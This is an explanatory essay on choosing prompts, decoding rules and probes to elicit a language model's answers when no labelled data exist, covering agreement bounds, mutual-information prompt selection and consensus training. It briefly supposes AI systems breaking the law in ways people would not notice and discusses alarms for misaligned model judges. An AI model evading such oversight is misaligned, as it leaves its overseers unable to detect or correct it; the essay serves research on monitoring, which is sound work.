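# Choosing how to elicit a model's knowledge when there are no labelled validation data

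## The choice and why it is hard without an answer key

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To get an answer from it, we must also decide how to word the question and how to turn the probabilities into a reply, or whether to look inside the model instead. An elicitation method is a complete set of these decisions, and two methods can get different answers to the same question from the same model. Normally it is easy to choose between methods, because we can test each one on a few hundred questions with known answers and keep the most accurate. When there are no known answers, because the task is new or because no person can supply them reliably, we have to choose some other way, and every alternative relies on an assumption that may be false.

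### One question, four methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting accurate answers from a model without human labels. They used questions such as whether a sequence of shell commands that a program ran on a server is malicious.

The simplest method is to show the model the commands, ask "Is the above sequence of commands suspicious?" and compare the probabilities of Yes and No as the next token. Canavan and colleagues calculate a score by subtracting the logarithm of No's probability from the logarithm of Yes's. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.55 and No 0.30, the score is ln 0.55 − ln 0.30 ≈ 0.61, which is above zero, so the commands are classified as suspicious.

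Another prompt might tell the model to explain each command before giving a verdict. Suppose the explanation ends in "no".

The answer can also change if we keep that longer prompt but change the decoding, which is the rule that picks each token from the probabilities. Instead of always taking the most probable token, we can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, run the prompt 50 times, and take a majority vote. If 31 of the 50 runs end in yes, the vote is yes. The vote can differ from the answer of the original single run because that run followed only one of many possible explanations, and most of the others may lead to a different answer.

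The last method uses a probe to read the answer from the model's activations instead of its written output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text, and a probe is a small classifier, usually linear, applied to them. In one common version, the experimenter records the activations with "Yes" appended to the question and again with "No" appended, then subtracts from each list the average for that word across questions, to remove the effect of the word itself. The score is the difference between the two lists along one chosen direction, and a negative score is read as "No". The result depends heavily on the direction, which the experimenter can fit to labelled examples or search for without them.

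The four methods get two yeses and two noes from a single model. Each is a candidate, meaning one of the elicitation methods under comparison. Another kind of candidate changes the model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further) on pseudo-labels, which are answers from a model or a vote that are used in training as if they were true.

The code that extracts the answer from a reply is also part of the method, and it can invalidate a comparison. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five small open models four-option questions and scored the first character of each reply. The models averaged 80% under four ordinary prompts but 14% under a prompt that asked for reasoning first, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the replies opened with words like "Let" or "Looking" rather than a letter. Searching the same replies for the final answer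 raised the average to 76%, and making the models finish with a single letter raised it to 81%. A score below chance reveals this kind of fault, but calculating the score requires labels, so without them somebody has to read the replies.

### How much depends on the choice

The wording of a prompt can change a small model's accuracy a lot. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over four wordings of the same task. On a sentiment benchmark, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice the size. Across ten models, they found no reliable relation between size and robustness to wording.

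For strong models on tasks they have nearly mastered, the wording of the prompt may not matter. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance test under three prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed procedure, and an instruction to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. Voting over five samples made no meaningful difference either. The decision to let the models reason did matter, since turning off their reasoning phase changed scores by up to 8 points.

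Most tasks without an answer key probably fall between these cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, given the reference answers. Changing only the amount of detail in the prompt flipped 2.5% of the verdicts on average, but 17.5% on the 47 most ambiguous items. Part of that difference is expected, because they used the judges' disagreement to identify the ambiguous items. Still, a low average can hide a lot of instability on exactly the questions people need help with.

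Probing a model's internal states can matter more than rewording the prompt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, then measured how often each scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A probe did better than the models' output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it, so no vote over the samples could have found it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that probes beat the model's own choices on multiple-choice tests. Both results come from probes fitted to known answers, so they are evidence that a better elicitation method can exist,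 but they leave open whether anyone could find it without labels.

### What the answer key does

The target task is the task of interest, and a labelled validation set is a batch of questions from it with known answers. The usual way to choose a method is to run every candidate on this batch and keep the one that gets the most answers right. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) does this for each of four models. It compares four prompt styles, and prompts with different numbers of worked examples, on validation data, then runs only the winning configuration on a separate test set. The separate test is needed because the winner has usually benefited from some luck in the comparison, which makes its validation score a little too high.

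Experiments on choosing without labels turn this around. The researchers take a task with known answers, hide the answers from the selection rule, and bring them out afterwards to grade its pick. Two baselines frame the grade. The oracle choice is the candidate one would pick knowing the true answers, and the average candidate is what a random pick gives in expectation. The usual measure is the share of the gap between them that a rule recovers:

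$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{chosen}} - a_{\text{average}}}{a_{\text{oracle}} - a_{\text{average}}}$$

where $a$ stands for accuracy on the target task. If five prompts score 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78%, the average is 70 and the oracle choice scores 78, so a rule that picks the 74% prompt recovers half the gap. A rule that picks the 66% prompt scores minus one half, which is worse than drawing lots. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, report an average of 90% for a rule that uses no labels, choosing among 20 prompt templates on each of eight datasets with the largest GPT-3 model.

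The measure needs reading alongside the raw accuracies because it is relative to the candidates on offer. On one of those eight datasets, a two-way task about word senses, the best of the 20 templates reached only 54%, so even perfect selection would have helped almost not at all. The measure also gives extreme values when the gap is tiny. On GPT-5's three law-test scores, picking either of the 98.6% prompts "recovers" −50%, although the loss is only about two questions in a thousand.

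### Three ways to lack labels

Sometimes labels are available but costly. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,084 questions from students and legal staff and had three specialists review them. Of the 1,042 questions that survived, 93% needed at least one edit. This work is slow, but anyone with a budget can pay for some of it and must then decide how few labels will do. Five is too few, at least when they also have to serve as the worked examples in the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used five labels in this way to choose among a dozen or so prompts for each kind of factual question. The chosen prompts recovered only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one just 56% of the time.

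In other cases labels exist only for a related or easier task, called the source task. Users then train or select a method on easy questions with known answers and hope it also works on the hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to the shell commands. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (If two malicious sequences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.) The probe reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one from the same family with 8 billion, and a user of the smaller model could not have foreseen the weaker result from the number comparisons.

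The choice is hardest when no human can label reliably. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Spending more on labelling does not help in such cases, and a bad choice of method can stay hidden until it does serious damage, because no validation score exists to reveal it. The particular danger is that the method picks up a salient feature, a property of the inputs that the model represents strongly whether or not it relates to truth. For example, a method can sort statements by political slant with perfect consistency while its user believes it is sorting them by accuracy.

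Researchers can only simulate the case where people can't label the data reliably. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this by having models predict a blogger's gender from a post, a task where the true answers are recorded but models are far better than people. Prompting the model with weak human labels failed to bring out its full ability. Relying on people to judge the prompts themselves isn't a safe fallback either. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people revised prompts without known answers, and only 9 ended up with better labels.

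This problem does not arise for work that a proof checker or test suite can verify, because one can run every candidate and keep whatever passes.

### What is left to go on

Without labels, four kinds of signal remain:

- Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer, or the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. On one hard benchmark the stated figures that Karmakar and Chatterjee collected from small models exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 points.
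- Agreement is the share of questions on which two candidates, or two samples from one model, give the same answer. It cannot settle truth alone: when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the majority answer wrong 48% of the time.
- Coherence is the degree to which answers to related questions fit together, so that a candidate does not call both a claim and its negation true.
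- Transfer is a candidate's measured accuracy on a source task, taken as a guide to the target task.

Truth inference builds on agreement. It estimates the true answers and each answerer's reliability together, from the answers alone.

### Ranking, estimating, answering

People who ask for the best elicitation method may want to rank the candidates and use the best one, to know how accurate a candidate is and decide whether to use it at all, or just to get the best answer to each question, whichever candidate it comes from. A signal that is good for one of these goals can be useless for another.

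All three differ on the Colombian benchmark. Manrique and colleagues compared 15 models there rather than 15 prompts, but the same reasoning applies. The ranking by multiple-choice accuracy closely matched the ranking by correctness of free-text answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The levels did not match, with the leading model scoring 0.905 on multiple choice and 0.447 on free text. The two scales differ, because the free-text figure is a grade for closeness to a reference answer rather than a share of questions right, but a user who took the 0.905 as a forecast would still be badly misled. Using multiple choice as a source task would have picked a near-best model for free text but given almost no indication of whether that model was good enough.

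A majority vote of the 15 models on the best answer to each question had an accuracy of 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. Without labels, the fair comparison is with a model picked at random. The 15 models average 0.746, so the vote gains almost ten points over a random pick and closes about three fifths of the gap to the best model.

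They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen random guessers facing four options would include at least one right guess 98.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{15}$), so the figure is weaker evidence than they take it to be that the models collectively know the answers.

A majority vote helps less when the candidates' errors are correlated, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose three candidates are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$ of the time. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the candidates agree on every question, including those they get wrong.

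Real models lie somewhere in between. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on the questions both got wrong in a four-option benchmark. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. (Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so for those questions one has to count how often both candidates are wrong together.) Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Replacing weak candidates with strong ones therefore raises accuracy but also makes the candidates more likely to give the same wrong answer when they fail.

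## What agreement and disagreement can show without labels

### Why agreement alone cannot identify the truth

Suppose five candidates answer 100 yes/no questions, and someone then reverses every answer. The same candidates still agree on the same questions, so every agreement figure stays the same, but a candidate that was 80% accurate is now 20% accurate. A rule based only on agreement can't distinguish these two situations without an assumption from outside the data.

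The usual assumption is that the candidates are right more often than not. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016), which estimates the error rates of human labellers, makes this assumption by requiring an average error rate below one half. Truth-inference models assume that errors are independent, but that is not enough by itself to identify the true accuracies. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) solved the equations for three yes/no classifiers with independent errors and got two solutions, the true accuracies and their mirror image. If the solutions put one classifier at either 100% or 0%, checking its answer to a single question is enough to tell which solution is correct.

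We can safely assume that a capable model is right more often than not on ordinary questions, since scoring 20% on yes/no questions takes as much knowledge as scoring 80%. But reversing all the candidates' answers to only some of the questions also leaves their agreement unchanged, so agreement can't reveal a misconception they all share. For example, if five candidates are right on all 100 questions and we reverse their answers to ten, they still agree on every question and are still right on 90.

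### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement is more informative, because two candidates that give different answers to a question can't both be right. Say that candidates A and B disagree on 30 of 100 yes/no questions. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is wrong, which makes 30 errors. On each of the other 70 they are either both right or both wrong, so errors there come in pairs. If they are wrong together on $s$ questions, then

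$$\text{errors of A} + \text{errors of B} = 30 + 2s.$$

The two candidates made at least 30 errors in total, so at least one of them made 15 or more and has an accuracy of at most 85%. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives the general form for yes/no classifiers, in which the average error rate equals the rate at which two of them are both wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree. Without labels, one can measure the disagreement but not the shared errors.

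Under this bound, A could be perfect and B 70% accurate, or the reverse. Both could also be far below 85%, since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 70. If A and B had agreed on all 100 questions, we could conclude only that their accuracies are equal, and that shared accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same counting works for more candidates. On any question, the number of candidates that are right can't exceed the size of the largest group giving the same answer. The candidates' average agreement with their majority vote is therefore a ceiling on their average accuracy. If five prompts match their majority vote 88% of the time on average, their average accuracy is at most 88%. They reach 88% only if the vote is right every time, so the figure isn't an estimate of their accuracy.

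A small labelling budget is best spent on the questions where A and B disagree. They score the same on the 70 questions where they agree, so those don't affect the difference in accuracy. If an expert checks the other 30 and finds A right on 20 and B right on 10, then A is ten percentage points more accurate across all 100, regardless of how many of the 70 they both got right.

This shortcut fails for some other measures, including F1, as *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) points out. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are right with the share of truly positive items it finds. In the paper's example, two classifiers disagree on three of ten items, only one of which is truly positive. The first classifier calls all three positive, and the second calls them all negative. Suppose both call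 the remaining seven positive. If all seven really are positive, the second classifier has the higher F1 (0.93 against 0.89). If none of them is, it has the lower F1 (0 against 0.18). Ranking candidates by F1 may therefore require labelling questions on which they agree.

### Alarms that need no labels

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this kind of counting. Its method lists every combination of scores that is arithmetically compatible with the observed answers, without assuming anything about how errors arise.

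Take a candidate that answers yes to 4 of 10 questions and no to 6. There are three unknowns: how many questions are truly yes, how many of the candidate's yeses are right, and how many of its noes are right. Before anyone looks at the answers, 286 combinations are possible. The candidate can't have more right yeses than yeses, or more right noes than noes, which leaves 210. Then comes a linear equation. Every truly-yes question received either a right yes or a wrong no, so

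$$\text{truly yes} = \text{right yeses} + (6 - \text{right noes}).$$

If seven questions in the test have a true answer of yes and only one of the candidate's noes is right, its other five noes fell on truly-yes questions, so two of its yeses are right. The equation cuts the list to 35 combinations. These still include both zero and ten right answers, so one candidate's tallies put no limit on its overall accuracy.

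The constraints become useful when several candidates must all meet a minimum accuracy. Suppose we use models as judges and require each to be right on more than half of the questions whose correct answer is yes and more than half of those whose correct answer is no. The procedure tries every possible number of yes questions and checks whether the tallies would let every judge meet the requirement. If no number works, at least one judge must fail the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm.

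With two judges and a 50% requirement, the alarm goes off if their yes counts differ by more than half the number of questions. On a test with $Q$ questions, $T$ of them truly yes, an adequate judge must say yes more than $T/2$ times and fewer than $T/2 + Q/2$ times. This range is $Q/2$ wide whatever the value of $T$, so two judges whose yes counts differ by more than that can't both be adequate.

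Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried the alarm on three models that judged 281 arithmetic answers from a fourth. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, Claude Haiku 146 and GPT-4 Turbo 234. Only the counts from Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo differed by more than half the test, or about 140 answers, so only that pair set off the alarm. The true labels confirm that both judges in the pair failed the requirement. Mistral Large caught only 11% of the incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 48% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku met the requirement for both correct and incorrect answers. The alarm could not have shown which judge in the pair was at fault, and it would not have gone off if all three judges had failed in the same way.

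The arithmetic has to be right for the conclusion to be certain, and in the best-known example it seems not to be. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, where a grader picks answer A, answer B or a tie. The later paper gives the tallies as 5 A, 10 B and 10 ties for the benchmark's authors, and 4 A, 18 B and 3 ties for GPT-4, and reports that any required accuracy above 46% sets off the alarm. But suppose the truth were 6 A, 14 B and 5 ties:

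| Grader | Right on A | Right on B | Right on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 of 6 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 4 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The authors' five surplus ties and GPT-4's four surplus Bs fill the remaining places, so the tallies fit exactly, and both graders score at least 60% on every kind of pair. A 50% alarm should therefore stay silent. (Measured against expert votes, both graders really were below 50% on at least one kind of pair. The tallies just don't prove it.)

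Comparing judges question by question reveals failures that their totals don't, as Corrada-Emmanuel also notes. Two judges might each say yes to 50 of 100 questions but never to the same one. Their totals are identical, but they disagree on every question, so they make 100 errors between them and can't both be more than 50% accurate.

NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, which documents the software for these checks, describes a formulation that runs in under a second, but recommends the package only for research and education. For someone choosing an elicitation method, the alarm is a reason to distrust a set of candidates, but it doesn't rank them. Ranking them from their answers alone requires further assumptions, such as independence, which *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) assumes. Even that model leaves out the questions on which all candidates agree, because those questions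 don't constrain any of its estimates.

### Agreement of one model with itself

We can also compare a model's answers to several versions of the same question. High agreement isn't enough to show that the answers are correct, because a candidate that answers "No" to everything is perfectly consistent. And an answer may change because the new wording changed the question's meaning.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) remove the second problem by using charts. Their program draws the same data in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting library, colours and gridlines, and calculates the right answer from the data. The meaning is the same in every style, so any disagreement comes from the model. They tested three open models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters and InternVL2-8B, on 1,050 charts each.

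Agreement here means the share of the eight answers that match the most common one. With enough samples, this share approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With few samples, the share is too high on average, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. If the most likely answer has a probability of 50% and three others have 20%, 20% and 10%, the expected agreement is 67% for two samples and 54% for eight.

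Whether high agreement implies a right answer depends on how widely the wrong answers spread. Khanbayov and Kurban call this spread $L$. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer and $b$ that of the most common wrong one, then

$$L = \frac{1-p}{b}.$$

If the leading answer is wrong, its share is $b = (1-p)/L$, which can't exceed $1/L$. A leading answer with a share above $1/L$ must therefore be right. Two invented cases show how much this matters:

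| | Right answer | Wrong answers | $L$ | Threshold $1/L$ | Agreement | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 40% | four, 15% each | 4 | 25% | 40% | right |
| Concentrated | 20% | one, 80% | 1 | 100% | 80% | wrong |

The answers of the model with concentrated errors agree with each other twice as much as the other model's do, but they are wrong. This could happen if the model reads the top of a stacked segment as the segment's height in every drawing. On a yes/no question only one wrong answer is possible, so $L$ is always 1 and no amount of agreement guarantees that the model is right, as the symmetry argument implies.

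Khanbayov and Kurban estimated $L$ on the charts where the leading answer was wrong. The median was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.67. These thresholds are rules of thumb, because a guarantee has to use the smallest $L$ that can occur, and $L$ was exactly 1 in 27 to 31% of the cases. When nearly all eight answers agreed, the models read the chart correctly 86 to 92% of the time. That is useful, but roughly one in ten of these confident answers was wrong.

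Calculating $L$ also requires the right answers. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on generated charts and then applying the threshold to charts without known answers. This assumes that errors are equally spread out on both kinds of chart. They did not test this on real charts, and their models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025.

Stronger models can also make concentrated errors. On the Colombian law questions, Manrique and colleagues found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that were the spread of wrong answers on a single question, $L$ would be about 1.15 and the threshold 0.87. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four large models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answer the same questions. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 competition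 mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The most common answer on MMLU-Pro was right only 46% of the time, so at least 24% of the unanimous answers must have been wrong.

The 14% may simply arise because some wrong options appeal to every model. Liu attributes it to the ten-option format, which supposedly forces wrong answers to coincide, but this is doubtful because more options should make coincidences rarer. Agreement is better evidence of correctness in open-ended mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible and models seldom give the same one.

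### Agreement compared with the model's own probabilities

Measuring agreement takes eight runs per question, so it should beat signals that need only one. Khanbayov and Kurban compared it with the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, a measure of how confident the model was as it wrote. The table shows each signal's AUROC, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

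| Model | Agreement | Token log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.907 | 0.875 |

Agreement was better than log-probability on two models, and the difference on the 3B model was within the margin of error. The results by chart type fit the theory. Log-probability was the better signal on scatter plots (0.903 against 0.804) and stacked bars, where most of the concentrated errors occurred. Combining the two signals beat log-probability alone on all three models, so a user who has both should probably combine them.

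The choice of variations matters more than their number. Two drawings of a chart got different answers 46% of the time if they came from different plotting libraries and 36% if they came from the same one. Most other changes of style had no measurable effect. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered this partly by accident. In an earlier run, a space in a folder name stopped one library from exporting images, and their program silently used the other library for every chart. Without that variation, agreement did worse than log-probability on all three models. Rewording a prompt eight times could fail in the same way. If the changes barely affect the model, the answers would agree because the inputs were nearly the same.

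### Training a model to agree with itself

Training a model on its own majority answers can raise its agreement while lowering its accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned the 7B model on 250 charts of five types, using the majority answer over eight drawings as a pseudo-label. They then tested it on those types and on 100 charts of types it had not trained on, pie and logarithmic. In all five runs, the accuracy of the majority answer fell, by 4 to 21 points on the types used in training and by 10 to 27 points on the new ones, while agreement on the new types rose.

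This follows from the definition of $L$, because training on the majority answer makes that answer more probable whether or not it is right. When it is wrong, the other answers, including the right one, lose probability, and the errors become more concentrated. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in mathematics, where wrong majorities also become much more common as problems get harder. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model began with almost no correct majorities on a competition mathematics test. Training pushed its agreement towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

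Consensus training sometimes helps. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) report gains from a similar method across nine benchmarks. They worked mostly with natural images and averaged the model's probabilities token by token instead of counting finished answers. They also restored the original weights before each new question, so a wrong consensus on one question could not damage the answer to the next. Khanbayov and Kurban kept the trained weights. Their five runs covered only one model and one training configuration, so they are good evidence that consensus training can backfire but not that it usually does. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers, describes the question as unsettled. Until someone settles it, a user without labels who sees agreement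 rise during training can't tell from that alone whether the model is getting better or worse.

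## Choosing a prompt from the model's output probabilities

Agreement uses only a model's final answers. Several other methods choose a prompt without labels by using the probabilities behind those answers, which also show how close each decision was. Most favour prompts that make the model confident on each question without making it give the same answer to every question. The best known, mutual information, worked well on GPT-3 in 2022. It relies on confident answers being right more often than less confident ones, and that assumption is less safe for models trained to follow instructions or to reason before they answer.

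### The procedure

Sorensen and colleagues choose a prompt in five steps:

1. Write some templates, which are prompts with a gap for the input. They wrote 20 by hand for each dataset and made them as different as they could, framing the same question as an exam, a chat between friends or a piece of Python code.
2. Check the output format on a few inputs. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" all mean yes, so add up their probabilities, do the same for no, and rescale the two totals to sum to 1. If the most probable next token is something like "I" or a line break, rewrite the template.
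3. Run every template on the same unlabelled inputs. They used 500 per dataset. These can be the very questions that need answers.
4. Score each template from the probabilities.
5. Use the template with the highest score, or combine the answers of the top five.

The second step matters because rescaling can hide a broken template. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.009 and No 0.001, rescaling turns these into 0.9 and 0.1. The template then seems to produce confident answers, although the model would almost always have written something other than Yes or No.

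With 20 templates and 500 inputs, the procedure takes 10,000 runs of one token each. Some of that computation is avoidable, because a template chosen with one model usually works on another. Sorensen and colleagues tested 64 pairings of a model that chooses the template with a model that answers, and the chosen template did worse than the average template in only one pairing.

### Mutual information

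The score in the fourth step is built from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

For a yes/no question, the entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain, 1 bit if it gives both answers a probability of 0.5, and 0.47 bits if it gives one of them 0.9. The mutual information of a template $t$ over $N$ inputs is the entropy of the average answer distribution minus the average entropy of the single answers:

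$$\text{MI}(t) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_i, t)\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p(y \mid x_i, t)\big).$$

The first term is high if the model uses all the possible answers across the dataset, and the second is low if it is confident about each input. Take five templates and four inputs whose true answers are yes, yes, no and no:

| Template | P(yes) on the four inputs | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Accuracy |
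|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 100% |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 100% |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0% |
| E | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% |

Mutual information correctly rules out template B, under which the model answers yes to every question. It is also much higher for A than for C, although both get every answer right. Template D is A with its answers reversed and has the same score, as expected from the symmetry argument about agreement. Template E is the more realistic danger because it scores as well as A, but its answers follow a salient feature unrelated to the question, such as the length of a sequence of shell commands.

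Sorensen and colleagues expected high scores to go with high accuracy because they believed GPT-3 was calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. They calculated that GPT-3 had passed over its training data 1.57 times on average, and earlier work suggested that networks stay calibrated when training stops that early.

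If a model were perfectly calibrated under every template, we would not need mutual information, because the average probability of its chosen answers would equal its accuracy. Template B would then be right 90% of the time, which could happen if nine in ten true answers were yes, but its mutual information would still be zero. The first term of the formula therefore guards against poor calibration, especially when a template's wording pushes the model towards one answer.

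They also argue more formally that filling in a template can't add information about the answer, so the template with the highest mutual information should lose the least of it. But the score measures information about the model's answer, not the right answer, as templates D and E show, so this isn't a good argument. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives a more modest interpretation, in which the score reflects how much uncertainty a confusing template adds, and this fits template C well.

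### Results on GPT-3

On the largest GPT-3 model, the chosen template was more accurate than the mean and median of the 20 templates on all eight datasets, and was the most accurate on three. Mutual information did not always rank templates by accuracy, however. On a reading-comprehension dataset where any token can be the answer, the top two templates were 82% and 80% accurate, but the 80% template had slightly higher mutual information (4.965 against 4.950).

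The method was less reliable on smaller models. Sorensen and colleagues tested eight models, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters. If we leave out two datasets on which almost every template was near chance, the method picked an above-average template 83% of the time across all eight models and every time on the two largest.

They also compared selection by mutual information with selection by accuracy on a few labelled examples. They drew between 2 and 256 examples at random, chose one template by its accuracy on them and another by mutual information on the same examples without labels, and repeated this 100 times for each size. With few examples, mutual information chose the better template on average, and even two examples were enough for it to find a template far above the average. As the number of examples grew, selection by accuracy often overtook it.

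We should expect this when the candidate prompts are similarly accurate. If a prompt is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on 16 labelled questions has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which can easily hide a five-point gap between two prompts.

Small labelled samples can do much better when the candidates differ more. *AgentSSL* (2026) compares ways of choosing among machine-learning programs written by AI agents. With 25 labels or fewer, methods that used labels chose programs much closer in accuracy to the best one than methods that used none did. Labelling randomly chosen examples worked about as well as choosing them by more elaborate methods. On one task, two of the elaborate methods found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched after 40 labels to one that was 30% less accurate. The candidates were trained programs rather than prompts, so this result doesn't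 contradict the one on GPT-3, but someone who can get 25 labels should not assume that a label-free score is the better choice.

Combining the top five templates helps guard against a bad template with a high score. On two of the eight datasets, leaving out the top template would have led to a much worse choice, which suggests that the method's success there was fragile. Combining the top five did at least as well as combining all 20 on seven of the eight datasets, with a quarter of the computation.

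### Other scores from the same probabilities

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared mutual information with several other rules. We can see how four of them differ from it by letting each choose among templates A, B and C:

| Rule | What it prefers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | varied answers, each confident | A |
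| Global entropy | an even count of final answers | A or C |
| Local entropy | high average entropy | C |
| Description length | lowest entropy, chosen separately for each input | A or B |
| Perplexity | prompt text that the model finds least surprising | depends on the wording |

Global entropy measures how evenly the final answers are split, regardless of the model's confidence in them. Local entropy uses the second term of mutual information with the opposite sign, so it favours prompts that produce less confident answers. The description-length rule is named after the number of bits needed to transmit an answer. It can use a different prompt for every question, but it has no protection against template B. Perplexity is the only rule in the table that doesn't use the answers. It measures how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, on the theory that a model handles familiar wording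 better.

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the prompts, and two of the researchers checked them. The team ran ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters and report mainly on one with 2.7 billion, because the others gave similar results. They measured performance as F1 averaged over the possible answers, divided by the F1 of the oracle choice.

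No rule was best on every dataset. Global entropy and description length did best on datasets where the true answers were evenly balanced, and mutual information did best on the others. Local entropy and perplexity did worse on average than picking a prompt at random. Perplexity's poor result may be partly due to the test, because the method was originally used with prompts that all began with the input, while Yang and colleagues put the input anywhere in the prompt.

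The best existing rule, global entropy, reached 87.79% of the oracle's F1, and a new combination of global entropy and description length reached 94.98%. The 90% on GPT-3 is a share of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, so it is not comparable with these figures. If the average prompt had an F1 of 0.50 (an invented figure), global entropy's F1 of 0.597 would recover 54% of the gap to the oracle's 0.680, and the new rule's 0.645 would recover 81%. The new rule also chooses a prompt for each question separately, and its results varied a lot when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on random halves of the prompt pool.

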